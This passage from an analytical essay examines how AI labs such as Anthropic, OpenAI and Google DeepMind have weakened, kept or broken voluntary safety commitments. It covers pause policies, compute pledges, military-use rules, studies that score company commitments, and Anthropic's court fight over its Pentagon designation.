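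A commercial lab would be most tempted to cut corners in a close race with a careless rival, and in that situation Anthropic has no duty to pause. Anthropic argues that pausing then would do harm, because the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but Anthropic also admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before the commitment had required it to pause.

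Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it had always called the policy a living document, and that it could have cheated quietly by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach. Announcing the change was more honest, but it also confirmed that the policy would last only as long as Anthropic's leaders thought it wise.

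#### What Anthropic has done since the rewrite

Some of Anthropic's later changes strengthened oversight. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed the trust's approval. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto in the hardest cases. But the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so it could remove this power without their consent.

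Anthropic has also met some of the new goals. It built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons and compared the system's results with those of its public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic graded itself on goals that it had chosen and thought it could achieve.

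Anthropic also delayed a model in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the delay would last six weeks or more, from November to January, to give the company time to improve its security. The company postponed this training run after it had dropped its written commitment to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants laws that would slow it down.

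The delay lasted only six weeks, and investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes wait, but only weak evidence that they would do so if it meant losing their lead.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI published its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The first version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the model's remaining risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards, and to continue developing a model only if that risk was "high" or lower.

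OpenAI replaced this version in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new one as having a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. But it also says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Outsiders can check whether OpenAI makes the announcement, but the other three conditions depend on its own judgement, which it would have to exercise while a rival was taking its customers.

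Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this clause and had also objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI replied that it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and for the models' behaviour. The new framework concentrates on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

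Google had added a similar condition two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers DeepMind's models, Google warned that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. So within about a year, three labs, only one of which had been sold, made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals did. If a change of owner were the main cause, we would expect Google DeepMind to differ more from the other two.

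### OpenAI's computing pledge and its rule on military use

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the promised share.

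OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it has kept the pledge. The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company has since bought vastly more. In theory, OpenAI could still use that amount for similar work before the four years end in July 2027, but the people who were supposed to use it left in less than a year. Any computing power OpenAI gave them was unavailable for training or running products, so the pledge required a direct sacrifice from the first day, unlike Anthropic's promise to pause.

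OpenAI changed its military policy even faster. Until January 2024 its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then removed those words during a general rewrite but kept a broader rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. It told reporters that the old wording would have ruled out helpful national security work, such as a cyber defence project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

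OpenAI's reason resembles Hassabis's objection to badly drawn limits and has the same weakness, since OpenAI could have made an exception for cyber defence and kept the rest of the ban. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor and a major supplier to the American military, may have encouraged the change, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

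Individual cases can mislead, since people notice broken promises more than kept ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It uses a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

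These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, so a company that protects its models well but keeps quiet about it would get no credit. A high score also does not mean that a pledge will last. OpenAI came first in a study published a year after it dissolved the team that was meant to receive a fifth of its computing power.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies under the Seoul commitments of 2024, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company specified how much risk it would accept, as the commitments required, or what level of capability would make it pause.

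Neither study was designed to compare independent labs with those inside larger firms. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the Seoul study, has published ratings of individual companies. The Future of Life Institute has too, and its expert panel grades safety more broadly.

| Lab | Ownership in 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 35% | C+ |
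| OpenAI | Independent | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | Built inside a large firm | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | Bought by Google in 2014 | 20% | C |
| xAI | Merged with X, under the same owner | 18% | D |

The two independent labs score higher than the others in both ratings, which fits the idea that large firms weaken safety policies. But the table includes only one lab that an outside company bought, Google DeepMind. The founders of both independent labs were also unusually worried about AI, which may explain the scores better than ownership does. Anthropic's ratings date from before it gave up its commitment to pause. The table suggests that independent labs write somewhat better policies, but it doesn't show that they keep them for longer. Showing that would take a study that followed the same pledges for years at both kinds of lab, and there seems to be none.

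Both kinds of lab have missed deadlines or claimed exceptions. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that the model was not advanced enough to need one. Anthropic published a list of its own lapses from its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. These lapses seem minor compared with the loss of a commitment to pause, but the reports matter because outsiders have little other information about the models' safety.

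### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The American military has used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the military do more with Claude than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

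Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic published its weaker safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

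Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Anthropic refused anyway. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

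#### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the government had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own models. The Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract even after declaring Anthropic a danger. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

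On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

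On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, a company can lose its defence business for keeping a safety limit, even though the government may not punish it for defending that limit in public.

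#### What the refusal cost

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation just before its public listing. It had reason to give a high figure because it was asking judges for help. The direct loss was much smaller, since its main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic had three days to decide, and when it refused, it could not have known how far the government would go or whether a court would step in.

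The refusal gave limited protection because the two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so a breach would probably have come to light only if someone inside the government had reported it. Even so, Anthropic kept the promise under a specific threat, a harder test than its commitment to pause ever faced. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers were signing contracts with the Pentagon.

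### Is ownership a better explanation?

Competition explains changes to the labs' general safety policies at least as much as ownership does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have very different owners, yet all three added conditions about rivals. Their own explanations deserve some caution, since a company that wants more revenue would rather blame a careless competitor than admit its motive. But a lab that expects to lose customers by waiting has the same reason to weaken its policy whether or not it has a parent company.

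Financial pressure is harder to separate from competition. It is the most likely reason OpenAI failed to deliver the computing power it had promised, because the company needed the same chips for its products. An owner might have added to this pressure by demanding profits, but it might also have eased it by paying for more chips. Alphabet, for example, covered DeepMind's losses for years.

Government pressure explains part of the labs' retreat from limits on military use, but not how it began. OpenAI lifted its ban in 2024 and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, well before Hegseth demanded contracts that permit any lawful use. At that stage the government was mainly an attractive customer. By the time Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, it had seen what happened to a supplier that refused Hegseth's demand.

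Ownership probably matters most when a lab has to decide whether to refuse. Hegseth's order would have barred every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. If Amazon had owned the lab, its large government business would have been at risk, and its directors would have had a strong reason to overrule Amodei. Google had a similar business to protect when it signed. Anthropic's independence left it free to refuse, but OpenAI agreed despite having much the same freedom. With only one refusal as evidence, we can't rule out that the views of Anthropic's founders explain it as well as the company's independence does.
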